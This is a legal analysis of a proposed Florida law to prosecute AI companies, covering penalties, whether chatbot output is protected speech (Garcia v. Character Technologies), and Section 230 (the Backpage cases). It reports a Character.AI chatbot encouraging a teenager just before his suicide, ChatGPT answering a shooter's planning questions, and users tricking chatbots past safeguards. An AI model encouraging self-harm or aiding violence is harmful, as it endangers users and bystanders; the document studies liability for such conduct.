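Both methods are hard to apply to businesses that build on the model. Suppose a clinic in Orlando uses a scheduling app that sends patients' messages to OpenAI's model through a server in Virginia. OpenAI sees a request from Virginia and can't directly tell that the patient is in Florida. To enforce the suspension, it would have to make the app's developer block Floridians too, or cut off the developer everywhere. The clinic would lose its software because of a crime it had nothing to do with. The National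 Law Review wrote of Tennessee's bill that developers rarely control how others adapt or deploy their models. If a company has published a model's weights, a court can't suspend the copies that people already run on their own machines.

A judge could limit the damage by giving business customers several months to switch, exempting hospitals and emergency services, or suspending only the model or feature involved in the crime. An order that affected people outside Florida would also face limits on a state's power to regulate interstate commerce.

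Suspension is still a more believable threat against OpenAI than it was against PG&E. Most of PG&E's customers could not get electricity elsewhere, and even Alsup's most drastic suggestion was to split the company into smaller utilities, which he thought would be easier to train to put safety first. ChatGPT's users could switch to a competitor the same day. But a future gunman could switch too, and if the competitor had weaker safeguards, suspending ChatGPT might make Florida less safe.

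### Charging executives

The proposal's reported penalties all apply to companies, but Uthmeier said in Tampa that his office was also examining how involved OpenAI's executives had been. Executives can be sent to prison, and a company can't serve a prison sentence for them.

Prosecutors in the Camp Fire case discussed charging individuals but decided they lacked the evidence, KQED reported. Alsup's comments suggest one reason such evidence can be scarce. PG&E had outsourced its tree inspections for decades, partly, he believed, to "manufacture a strategic defense". When a contractor missed a dangerous tree, PG&E could say it had relied on professionals. An AI company could likewise hire an outside firm to test its models or review flagged accounts, then blame that firm for whatever it missed. A Florida law could remove this excuse by keeping the company responsible for testing even when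 it hires someone else to do it.

Florida can already charge an executive as a principal if it can prove intent, or perhaps with manslaughter by culpable negligence. A new offense could punish an executive who knew of a specific danger, had the power to fix it and chose not to. The law should not make authority alone enough for guilt, as it was in the supermarket rat case. The penalty there was a $250 fine, but under a law that carried a prison sentence, the same rule could imprison a chief executive for failures that careful testing hadn't found.

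Personal liability also has a drawback, since an executive who could go to prison for knowing about a danger has a good reason to avoid finding out. A law aimed at executives would therefore work best if it also required staff to report serious test failures to a named senior manager.

### Does punishing a company deter anyone?

Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $20 million a year, and going without it brings a 5% chance of conviction each year. A company that cared only about money would skip the measure unless it expected a conviction to cost more than $400 million. Fines of $3 million are far too small to deter such a company. State senator Jerry Hill, who represented San Bruno, called the 2017 sentence "shameful" for a company making over a billion dollars in profit (KQED).

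Investors did not seem worried either. PG&E's shares rose by as much as 21% before the market opened on the day news of the Camp Fire plea came out, according to Claims Journal (2020). However, the company had also just reached a deal with California's governor over its bankruptcy plan, which may explain the rise.

PG&E's record is discouraging. A county jury found it guilty in 1997 of causing a wildfire (Los Angeles Times 2020), so by 2020 it had three sets of criminal cases behind it. But its criminal fines were always tiny, and the case is therefore weak evidence of what a large fine would do. None of the disasters Alsup listed from the probation years was a gas explosion. Perhaps PG&E fixed the problem for which regulators, prosecutors and the monitor had punished it, while neglecting another that they had not yet addressed.

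The main objection to large fines is that they hurt people who did nothing wrong. Shareholders deserve the least sympathy, since they profit when a company saves money on safety and can vote out its directors, though recent buyers had no say in earlier decisions. PG&E's customers have a better complaint, because they had no other utility to turn to. Alsup pointed out that the company paid its managers' salaries and bonuses from revenue it collected from customers. OpenAI would find it harder to pass a fine on to its users, because they could leave if it raised prices.

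A suspension would disrupt service for users immediately, while a monitorship would barely affect them. A monitorship also doesn't depend on managers correctly weighing the risk of a future fine. If Florida wants to change how chatbots behave, a monitor with a specific list of things to check looks like the best of the four penalties, backed by a revenue-based fine so the company takes the list seriously.

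## Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech: Garcia v. Character Technologies

A company convicted under Uthmeier's law would surely argue that Florida had punished it for speech. The First Amendment limits a state's power to punish speech, but courts have not settled whether it covers a chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Orlando put off deciding that question in a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy.

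### The suit over Sewell Setzer's death

Sewell Setzer III spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose AI characters include figures from fiction. According to his mother's complaint, he felt he had fallen in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the chatbot what it would say if he came home right then. It answered, "please do my sweet king," and he killed himself moments later.

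His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She claimed that the app was a defective product, that the defendants were negligent and failed to warn users, and that they broke the same Florida consumer protection statute the state now relies on against OpenAI. Judge Anne Conway set out these claims in her May 2025 order, which Garcia (2025) attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, her statement to a Senate subcommittee.

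Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote, and that the conversations did not fall into any category of unprotected speech, such as incitement or obscenity. Courts had often thrown out suits that blamed a film or a game for a suicide or a killing, and the company wrote that "the medium makes no difference," as quoted by Courthouse News.

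### What the judge decided

Conway first held that the company could assert its users' rights. Courts have let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer, and she thought Character Technologies was in much the same position.

The company then had to show that there was speech for those users to receive. It compared its chatbots to video-game characters and to people on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway thought this missed the point, because the company had not explained *how* a chatbot resembles them. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and it protected social media companies' choices about what to publish because those choices are themselves expressive. Character Technologies, she wrote, failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An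 LLM is a large language model.)

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on social media. Barrett had suggested that if a platform told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool decide which ones were hateful, no human might have made an expressive choice. At least at that stage, Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this example, and she wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

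Conway decided only that the company had not yet persuaded her that its chatbot's output was speech. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and the company could have tried again with evidence. Some accounts described the ruling more broadly. Courthouse News reported that Conway had said large language models are not speech, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, took the order to mean that the outputs are not protected.

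Her reasoning on product liability was also limited. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and she cited a federal appeals court's refusal to do so when families blamed games, films and websites for a killer's actions. But she also followed a Florida trial court, which had held that the Lyft app was a product when a plaintiff said its design had distracted a driver. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, including its human mannerisms and its failure to check users' ages, but not for her complaints about ideas or expressions within the app.

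A less famous part of the order may interest Florida's prosecutors, because Conway let Garcia argue that a chatbot's messages broke a criminal law. One of Garcia's negligence claims relied on a state criminal statute against simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. Conway let the claim proceed mainly because neither side had properly argued whether the statute covered the messages. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, reasonably asks how the company could have had the state of mind that the statute requires.

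Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting Character Technologies. Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs, whereas the platforms in *Taamneh* had given ISIS the same service as everyone else. Conway still required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and said that recklessness was not enough. She found it plausible that Google had this knowledge because its staff had researched the dangers of the underlying model.

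### How the case ended, and how much the order counts

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, and the court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement "in principle" also covered several other families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

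No higher court reviewed the order. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, notes that defendants in federal court usually can't immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. FIRE had supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating and finding information.

A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, or the Florida state courts that would hear a prosecution under Uthmeier's law. Florida can cite the order to show that a federal judge doubted chatbot output is speech, but OpenAI can answer that she left the question open and that the parties never finished arguing it.

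Binding precedents on related questions are less favorable to the state. Conway quoted the statement "speech is speech" from *Wollschlaeger v. Governor of Florida* (2017), in which the Eleventh Circuit struck down most of a Florida law restricting what doctors could ask their patients about guns. In 2020 the same court blocked local bans on talk therapy meant to change minors' sexual orientation. These decisions bind federal trial judges in Florida, and a company would probably challenge the law in their courts before anyone enforced it. The decisions could also make the medical part of Uthmeier's plan harder to defend, since a state can't avoid the First Amendment just by calling advice "conduct".

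### The company as speaker, the user as listener

The chatbot has no rights of its own, as Conway noted in a footnote citing a 1983 case in which the Eleventh Circuit refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. But OpenAI and the people who use ChatGPT do have rights.

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are the company's own speech, or that it acts as an editor by training the model to say some things and refuse others. The editor argument works well for deliberate choices, such as training a model not to praise terrorists, but is much weaker for an answer that nobody at the company wanted. OpenAI would probably not tell a jury that ChatGPT's reply about the student union expressed the company's views.

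OpenAI would also take a risk in a criminal case if it claimed the chatbot's answers as its own speech. A prosecutor has to prove that the company did or said something to help the gunman, and OpenAI would have supplied that part of the proof itself. Goldman suspects that Character Technologies emphasized its users' right to receive words for a similar reason, since that argument lets the company avoid saying who wrote them.

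Supreme Court precedent supports the listener argument. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The people who wanted to read it had their own constitutional rights, even though the rights of the foreign governments that sent it were doubtful. Dobson Santiago (2026) argues in *The Listener's First Amendment* that a chatbot's user is in the same position, and that courts should ask whether the words carried meaning for the reader, regardless of what produced them.

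On the other side, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in Garcia's case that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because software generates it statistically. It compared this to copyright law, which does not protect work that no human created. The argument works reasonably well against a company that claims to be the speaker, but poorly against a claim made on behalf of readers, who can learn just as much from a paragraph about the French Revolution whether or not anyone intended it.

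The best reason to expect courts to protect chatbot answers is that states could otherwise dictate what chatbots say. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may say. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gave the example of a law allowing chatbots to recognize only two genders. A legislature with different politics could require them to recognize more, and any legislature could forbid them to criticize the governor. Higher courts will probably want to prevent such laws, so they are likely to hold that the First Amendment covers at least most of what chatbots write.

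### Other rulings in 2025 and 2026

Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia state judge treated ChatGPT's output much more like ordinary speech. Radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters could not show "actual malice", a First Amendment rule that protects people who make mistakes about public figures. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* (2025) contrasts the two decisions and says the Georgia court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive. But as Dobson Santiago points out, the judge applied the rule without deciding whether the output was speech.

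Goldman faults Conway for ignoring *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois decision that rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The court wrote that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful." The decision helps AI companies against claims of addictive design, although it concerned games made by people, not AI.

A federal judge in California reached the opposite result in August 2026, refusing to block a state law that restricts personalized social media feeds for children. The judge called such a feed a "mirror" of the user's own interests, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported a ruling that algorithms predicting what will interest a child aren't protected speech. Florida could argue that ChatGPT likewise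 reflects whatever the user brings to it, but the comparison is hard to extend because a chatbot writes sentences rather than only ranking posts.

The next ruling may come in a suit over the Florida State shooting. The widow of one of the men who died has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December 2026, no decision had been reported on that question or on OpenAI's argument about factual information.

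### The exceptions Florida could use

Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, Florida could punish companies for some of them, because the First Amendment has exceptions for words closely tied to crime. Outside those exceptions, a law that punishes speech for its content must pass strict scrutiny, so the state needs a compelling reason and can restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing murder is a compelling reason, so the dispute would be over whether the law restricts too much other speech.

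The table lists the most relevant exceptions. The last one covers threats, which have little to do with ChatGPT's answers, but it is the Supreme Court's main guide to when recklessness is enough to punish speech.

| Exception | What the words must do | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement: *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) | Be likely to produce imminent lawless action | Intent to produce it |
| Speech integral to a crime: *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) | Form part of carrying out another crime | Whatever that crime requires |
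| Solicitation and facilitation: *United States v. Hansen* (2023) | Request, or help with, a particular unlawful act | Intent that the act take place |
| Instructions for murder: *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) | Give detailed help to a killer | Intent to help, which the publisher had conceded |
| True threats: *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) | Convey a threat of violence | At least recklessness |

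*Giboney* looks the most promising because it doesn't itself require a particular mental state. A union of ice peddlers had picketed a Kansas City ice company to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. An agreement to do that would have broken Missouri's law on restraint of trade, so a court could stop the picketing even though it involved speech. But a state can't make some speech a crime and then call it unprotected because it is integral to that crime. Florida would have to tie ChatGPT's answers to a separate crime, such as the gunman's murders. Under existing law, it would have to do that through aiding and abetting, which requires intent.

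The Supreme Court took that route in *Hansen*. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from noncitizens by falsely promising that they could become citizens if Americans adopted them. He was convicted under a federal statute that forbids "encouraging or inducing" people to live in the country illegally. Read literally, those words could cover a grandmother who tells her grandson, who is in the country illegally, that she hopes he stays. The Court upheld the statute by reading them to mean solicitation and facilitation, both of which require intent to bring about a specific unlawful act.

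The case with the closest facts is *Rice v. Paladin*. In 1993 a contract killer murdered a Maryland woman, her disabled son and his nurse, following advice from a book called *Hit Man*. Their families sued the publisher. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher, even though the book was written for the general public. However, the publisher had conceded, for the purpose of the motion before the court, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI will not concede the same. The court warned that in some contexts the First Amendment may forbid liability if a publisher merely knew or could foresee that somebody would misuse its information.

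*Counterman* gives Florida some room to require a mental state lower than intent. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of frightening messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him without proving that he understood how they would come across. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction, holding that the state had to show he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would see his messages as threats. A "should have known" standard was too low because it would make people afraid to say lawful things. If chatbot answers are speech, copying the wording in HB 1159 would therefore be dangerous, and strict liability would be worse.

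The Court explained in *Counterman* that incitement needs a higher standard because it is so close to political advocacy. Florida could argue that practical help with a murder is far from political advocacy, so recklessness should be enough. It could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court allowed the federal government to punish people for giving expert advice to groups they knew were terrorist organizations, even if they wanted only to promote peace. But that law required knowledge, and the Court gave the government extra deference on national security. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a state can punish reckless facilitation.

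### Three answers

Consider a future gunman who gets one of three answers from a chatbot.

The first is a fact he could have found in any library, such as when a student union is busiest, and he hasn't said why he wants to know. This answer is almost certainly protected, because it contains no encouragement to act and other people ask the same question for ordinary reasons. A human lookout who told a burglar a similar fact, such as when the neighbors go to work, could be guilty, but only because the lookout wanted the burglary to happen. Sharing the fact isn't a crime without that intent, and a company that answers millions of such questions has none. A law that punished this answer without a strict requirement about the company's state of mind would probably fail a First Amendment challenge.

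In the second case, which is Florida's strongest, the user has written that he intends to kill people at the union, and the chatbot adapts its advice to his plan. A person who gave this advice would be guilty as an accomplice, and the First Amendment would be no defense. The listener argument is also weakest here, because the user has no legitimate interest in receiving the help. If the statute requires intent, the company still could not be convicted, because no employee wanted the killing. If it requires recklessness, a court would have to go further than *Hansen* and *Rice*. It might well do so, or uphold the law under strict scrutiny, because a company can refuse to help people who announce a murder with little effect on what it tells other users.

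The third answer is active encouragement, in which the chatbot tells a wavering user to go through with his plan. Most people would find this the most shocking of the three, but it is harder to punish than tailored help. Incitement requires intent, and the violence must be imminent. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court overturned the conviction of a protester who had said that the crowd would take the street later. Telling the user to act within the hour might meet the test for imminence, but encouraging a plan for next month would not. Solicitation has no such time limit but still requires intent. The GUARD Act may conflict with that requirement because it combines "solicits, induces, or coerces" with reckless disregard.

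A court could decide that a chatbot's private encouragement of a killer has so little to do with politics that a lower standard applies. Florida would be unwise to depend on that outcome. If the chatbot both encouraged the user and helped him plan, prosecutors would do better to base the charges on its help with the planning.

Ikner's published messages fall between the first two answers because his questions suggested a plan he never stated. The more a jury has to infer, the more the case resembles the library fact.

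### Vagueness and overbreadth

A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide what it forbids. Courts allow some imprecision in laws for businesses, which can ask their lawyers, but they are stricter about criminal laws and stricter still about laws that restrict speech. The phrase "participates in a crime" would be vulnerable to a vagueness challenge if the law didn't define it. Requiring knowledge or recklessness helps, because it protects people who break the law by accident, but a company can't knowingly commit an offense if it can't tell what the offense is.

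The proposal could also be challenged as overbroad. A court can strike down a whole law if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may properly forbid. The Tampa announcement referred to "a crime" without limiting the kind. The First Amendment protects explaining civil disobedience, but a sit-in is usually a trespass. A chatbot that explained to students how the civil rights movement organized sit-ins could therefore have facilitated a crime if the students then held a sit-in.

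The state would reply that it can prosecute only if a crime or attempt follows, which happens after very few conversations. That limit reduces the number of convictions but not the pressure on companies, because they can't know in advance which users will go on to commit or attempt a crime. To get the whole law struck down, a challenger would still have to meet the Supreme Court's test in *Moody*, which requires courts to compare a law's unconstitutional applications with all its constitutional ones.

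A Florida court could also uphold a loosely worded statute by reading it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Hansen*. But the natural way to narrow "participates" is to require intent, and a law read that way would give Uthmeier little power he doesn't already have.

### Wording that could survive

Requiring intent would be safest, but the law would then almost never apply to OpenAI. A more ambitious bill might read: "A company commits an offense if (1) a chatbot it controls gives a user specific help with killing or seriously injuring someone after the user has stated that purpose, (2) the user then commits or attempts the crime, and (3) the company consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the chatbot would give such help to users who had stated such a purpose."

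This wording limits the offense to serious violence, which excludes the sit-in. It covers "help" but not encouragement, so the state need not argue over incitement. It protects the library fact, because nobody has stated a purpose, and it gives companies a fairly clear instruction. Its weakest point is the recklessness standard, which a court might reject. The Legislature could prepare for that by adding a separate, more serious offense that requires knowledge, and a clause keeping each offense in force if a court strikes down the other.

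The word "stated" would probably exclude Ikner's conversation. The drafters could write "stated or made plain" instead, which might cover a user who spends a morning asking about a massacre, its publicity, the guns and the crowd. But jurors who already know what the user did afterward would find almost any purpose plain. If Florida wants the broader phrase, it should at least tell jurors to judge the conversation as it stood when the chatbot answered.

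Florida could also try to avoid the speech problem by punishing bad design, such as releasing a chatbot without testing it or switching off a safeguard. Prosecutors would not have to prove that any particular answer was criminal, and Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas supports this approach. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. Dobson Santiago defends it but admits that a chatbot's design and its output are often the same thing. A duty to test for dangerous answers depends on the content of the answers, but it restricts much less speech than a law that punishes the answers themselves, because the company can still decide how to respond to a hunter or a novelist.

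## Section 230 and state prosecutions: the Backpage case

Even if Florida wrote a law that satisfied the First Amendment, OpenAI could argue that Section 230 overrides it. This 1996 federal statute shields online services from liability for content that other people supply, and it has stopped state prosecutors before. In October 2016 California charged three men who ran or had owned Backpage, a classified-ad website, with crimes connected to prostitution. A judge threw out the case two months later.

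### The charges against Backpage's executives

Backpage sold ads in its "Adult Services" category. Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, charged its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and its former owners, Michael Lacey and James Larkin, with conspiracy to commit pimping. In California, pimping includes knowingly living off a prostitute's earnings. Ferrer also faced nine counts of pimping, five of them involving minors, according to the Dallas Observer.

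Harris knew that Section 230 was an obstacle. In 2013, she had signed a letter to Congress saying that the statute "prevents State and local law enforcement agencies from prosecuting" Backpage, as law professor Goldman (2016) pointed out in *Backpage Executives Defeat Pimping Charges Per Section 230*.

Her prosecutors tried to get around this by arguing that the defendants had created content themselves. Backpage staff had copied pictures and details from escort ads to fill two other websites, a dating site called BigCity and an escort directory called EvilEmpire. For BigCity, they also added a line stating whether the person was interested in men, women or everyone.

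Judge Michael Bowman rejected the prosecution's argument in the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Court's Final Ruling on Demurrer* (2016). He treated the copied ads as republication, which Section 230 protects as much as the original posting, and thought the added line did nothing to make the ads unlawful. He considered charging for ads and setting rules for them ordinary publishing decisions, even if the defendants knew that many of the ads were for prostitution. Bowman acknowledged that sex trafficking is serious but wrote that Section 230's protection was "for Congress, not this Court, to revisit." Harris said she was "extremely disappointed" (the Los Angeles Times' *Pimping charges against Backpage.com chief executive tossed out by judge* (2016)).

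Her office filed a new 40-count complaint the same month. On 23 August 2017, Judge Lawrence Brown again dismissed the pimping counts but let 25 money-laundering counts go ahead, according to the magazine Reason (2017). The surviving counts rested on an allegation that the defendants had tricked payment companies. American Express, for example, had said it would stop handling Backpage's payments, and the defendants allegedly used shell companies to keep receiving money.

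A court could rule on the alleged deception without considering the content of any ad. If the crimes are the company's own rather than its customers', "immunity must fail," Brown wrote in the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Ruling on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss under Penal Code Section 1004*.

*Backpage Executives Must Face Money Laundering Charges Despite Section 230* (Goldman, 2017) noted that bills to change Section 230 were already pending in Congress. In 2018, in direct response to cases like Bowman's, Congress added a narrow exception that lets states bring certain criminal charges related to sex trafficking. The federal code, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, has no similar exception for state charges of murder or fraud, or for AI.

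### How the statute works

Section 230 protects a defendant if the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", the charge treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information comes from "another information content provider."

ChatGPT almost certainly meets the first condition, because the definition covers any service that lets many users reach a server. The second is usually met if the crime consists of what the chatbot told someone. Most of the dispute would be about the third. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online (*47 USCS § 230*). If OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating ChatGPT's answers, as courts interpret those words, Section 230 does not protect it from liability for them.

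Two other provisions determine what prosecutors can do when the shield applies. One preserves federal criminal law, so Section 230 did not bar the Justice Department from charging Lacey and Larkin in 2018. The other forbids liability "under any State or local law that is inconsistent with this section." States can enforce laws consistent with the statute, but Bowman and Brown both held that the prohibition covers criminal charges as well as lawsuits.

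Uthmeier's law would be a state law, so Section 230's exception for federal crimes would not cover it. Florida probably couldn't get around that limit by writing a federal offense into its own statute. California had based two of its money-laundering counts partly on a federal law against promoting prostitution across state lines, and Brown dismissed both because they still depended on other people's ads. The 2018 amendment also suggests that the exception doesn't cover state charges, since Congress would hardly have needed to allow state trafficking charges if states could already bring them.

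Section 230 would not block charges under the GUARD Act, the pending federal chatbot bill, because the bill would create federal crimes. If a federal prosecutor and a Florida prosecutor charged the same company over the same conversation, Section 230 could block only the Florida case.

A new state statute written specifically for online services is no safer from a Section 230 challenge. In 2012, Washington State made it a crime to knowingly publish certain sex ads involving minors, and Backpage sued before the law took effect. A federal judge blocked the law, partly because Section 230 probably overrode it. OpenAI could bring the same kind of suit against Florida as soon as the governor signed a bill.

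Section 230's protection also doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. A service generally keeps it even if it knows a user's post is illegal. Requiring recklessness or knowledge would improve the Florida law's chances under the First Amendment, but it would not save the law from Section 230 if courts treated ChatGPT's answers as somebody else's content.

### Who wrote the answer?

When Ikner asked when the student union was busiest, ChatGPT, not another person, wrote the reply, using a model that OpenAI had trained and was running on its own service. On an ordinary reading of "creation", OpenAI was responsible for at least part of that answer. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* and Baughman's *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) both make this argument. Reason reported that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman,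 thinks it doesn't protect chatbot output.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same thing at a Supreme Court argument in 2023. He said that AI can now produce material that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content," according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Those verbs echo the statute's list of things that protected software may do. A chatbot that shortens a news article is arguably digesting content, but one that advises a gunman about a crowd is doing something else. But Gorsuch's remark was not a ruling, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

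The contrary argument relies on the fact that a model learns from text other people wrote and answers only when a user asks it something. The law professor Jess Miers has emphasized users who get around a chatbot's safeguards. If a man spends an hour tricking ChatGPT into describing a bomb, he is responsible for much of the result. Goldman partly agrees with her, calling the model and the user "co-creators". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that nobody fits the definition neatly because the user doesn't control the answer, the developer doesn't write that particular response, and the model is not a legal person.

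Courts don't read the phrase "in part" entirely literally. A literal reading would seem to settle this in Florida's favor, since a co-creator is responsible for part of the content. But Backpage's staff wrote part of every BigCity profile, and Bowman still ruled that the company was protected.

Many courts instead use the material-contribution test, under which a service loses the shield if it contributed to what makes the content illegal. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. It lost the shield because it had demanded the discriminatory answers. Yelp kept the shield when it added star ratings to users' reviews, because the ratings did not make a review defamatory.

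The test can support a state criminal conviction. Kevin Bollaert ran a "revenge porn" website in California that made users enter the full name, age, location and Facebook link of anyone whose nude photograph they posted. He ran a second site where victims could pay to have the pictures removed. A jury convicted him of extortion and of misusing personal information, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that his site's design had materially contributed to the illegal content. Prosecutors cited this decision against Backpage, but Bowman found the case different because Backpage had not required its users to enter anything unlawful.

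OpenAI could use the material-contribution test in a case like Ikner's. It is legal to tell someone when a student union is busy. Ikner's plan connected that information to a crime, and the plan came entirely from him, so OpenAI could argue that it contributed nothing to the illegality. This is the company's best Section 230 argument, and it fits its claim that ChatGPT only repeated facts from public sources.

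A better reply for Florida is that ChatGPT supplied every word of its answer. Courts developed the test for websites that publish other people's words, to decide how much a site can add before the words become partly its own. Bowman wrote that a court must "trace the pedigree of the statement" to find who is responsible for it. In the Backpage case, that was a person who had placed an ad. ChatGPT's answer traces back to a very large body of training text, whose writers did not write the answer or know Ikner, and then to OpenAI.

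Other uses of a chatbot are harder to classify. If ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page word for word, it is acting like a search engine, and OpenAI would have a good case for Section 230 immunity. If a kidnapper has it fix the spelling in a ransom note, the threat is still entirely his. But if it makes the note more frightening at his request, it has contributed to what makes the note illegal.

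### What courts have decided about AI

According to Baughman, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI by February 2026. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the question one of first impression. The most closely related decisions concern companies that use software to sort, recommend or alter what other people post.

| Case | What the software did | Result under Section 230 |
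|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook* (2019) | Suggested Hamas material to users | Protected |
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) | Moderated users' content with generative AI | Protected |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child | Not protected |
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Enhanced or revised ads | Depends on how much Meta contributed, a question of fact |

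*Forrest* and *Bouck* are the most useful rulings for Florida. The advertisers in those cases started with their own material, whereas ChatGPT writes an answer from only a user's question. If Meta can lose Section 230 protection by improving someone else's ad, OpenAI should find it harder to keep that protection for ChatGPT's answers. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a trend in this direction. However, both rulings came on early motions to dismiss, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that *Bouck* does not bind other courts and that appeals courts may never adopt its reasoning.

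A decision about the data company LiveRamp bears on the training-data argument. LiveRamp allegedly sold files about people, and the court held that it was a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for creating those files. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, objects to the court's suggestion that a company loses Section 230 protection by "shaping" content. He has a point, since nearly every website shapes what it displays. But the basic result seems right, because a company that assembles a new file on someone has created content, even if all the facts in it came from elsewhere.

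The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that courts in chatbot lawsuits have mostly discussed how companies designed the systems and what harm they could foresee. The Orlando ruling in Garcia's case did the same and did not settle whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's words.

A ruling on 10 August 2026 made Section 230 less valuable even to companies entitled to its protection. California and others had sued Meta, and a trial judge rejected part of its Section 230 defense. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen (2026) held for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that Meta could not appeal that rejection immediately. Masnick and Beadon criticize the decision in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, because they think the statute's main benefit is getting bad cases dismissed at the start. The ruling doesn't bind Florida's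 courts, but if they took the same approach, OpenAI might have to go through a criminal trial before any higher court considered its defense.

### OpenAI's defenses in Florida

As of early December 2026, no public reports show OpenAI relying on Section 230 in a Florida case. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, anticipated the defense and argued against it in a suit she filed in May, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). But the grounds Law360 reported for OpenAI's motion to dismiss were lack of knowledge and no duty to warn, not Section 230. The argument then moved to the First Amendment.

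OpenAI may think the Section 230 defense is weak. It may also want to avoid a ruling that chatbot companies are content providers, which plaintiffs in other cases would cite. The defense is also hard to reconcile with any claim that ChatGPT's answers are the company's own speech, because it treats those answers as someone else's content. OpenAI can argue both positions in the alternative, as defendants often do, but a judge may reasonably ask how both can be true of the same sentence.

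OpenAI could still raise Section 230 later, and a criminal charge would give it a much stronger reason to use every defense it has.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could remove the doubt by amending the statute. Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator behind the GUARD Act, proposed a bill in 2023 to make clear that AI companies have no immunity from civil or criminal liability for what their systems generate. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it in the Senate by objecting (Fortune, 2025). The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Hawley has continued to call for repealing all of Section 230.

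Hawley's bill is weak evidence that Section 230 already protects chatbots, though OpenAI could argue that he would not have needed the bill otherwise. Legislators often try to settle a question before a court gets it wrong, and Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune that Hawley was acting because he expected courts to stretch the statute as far as they could.

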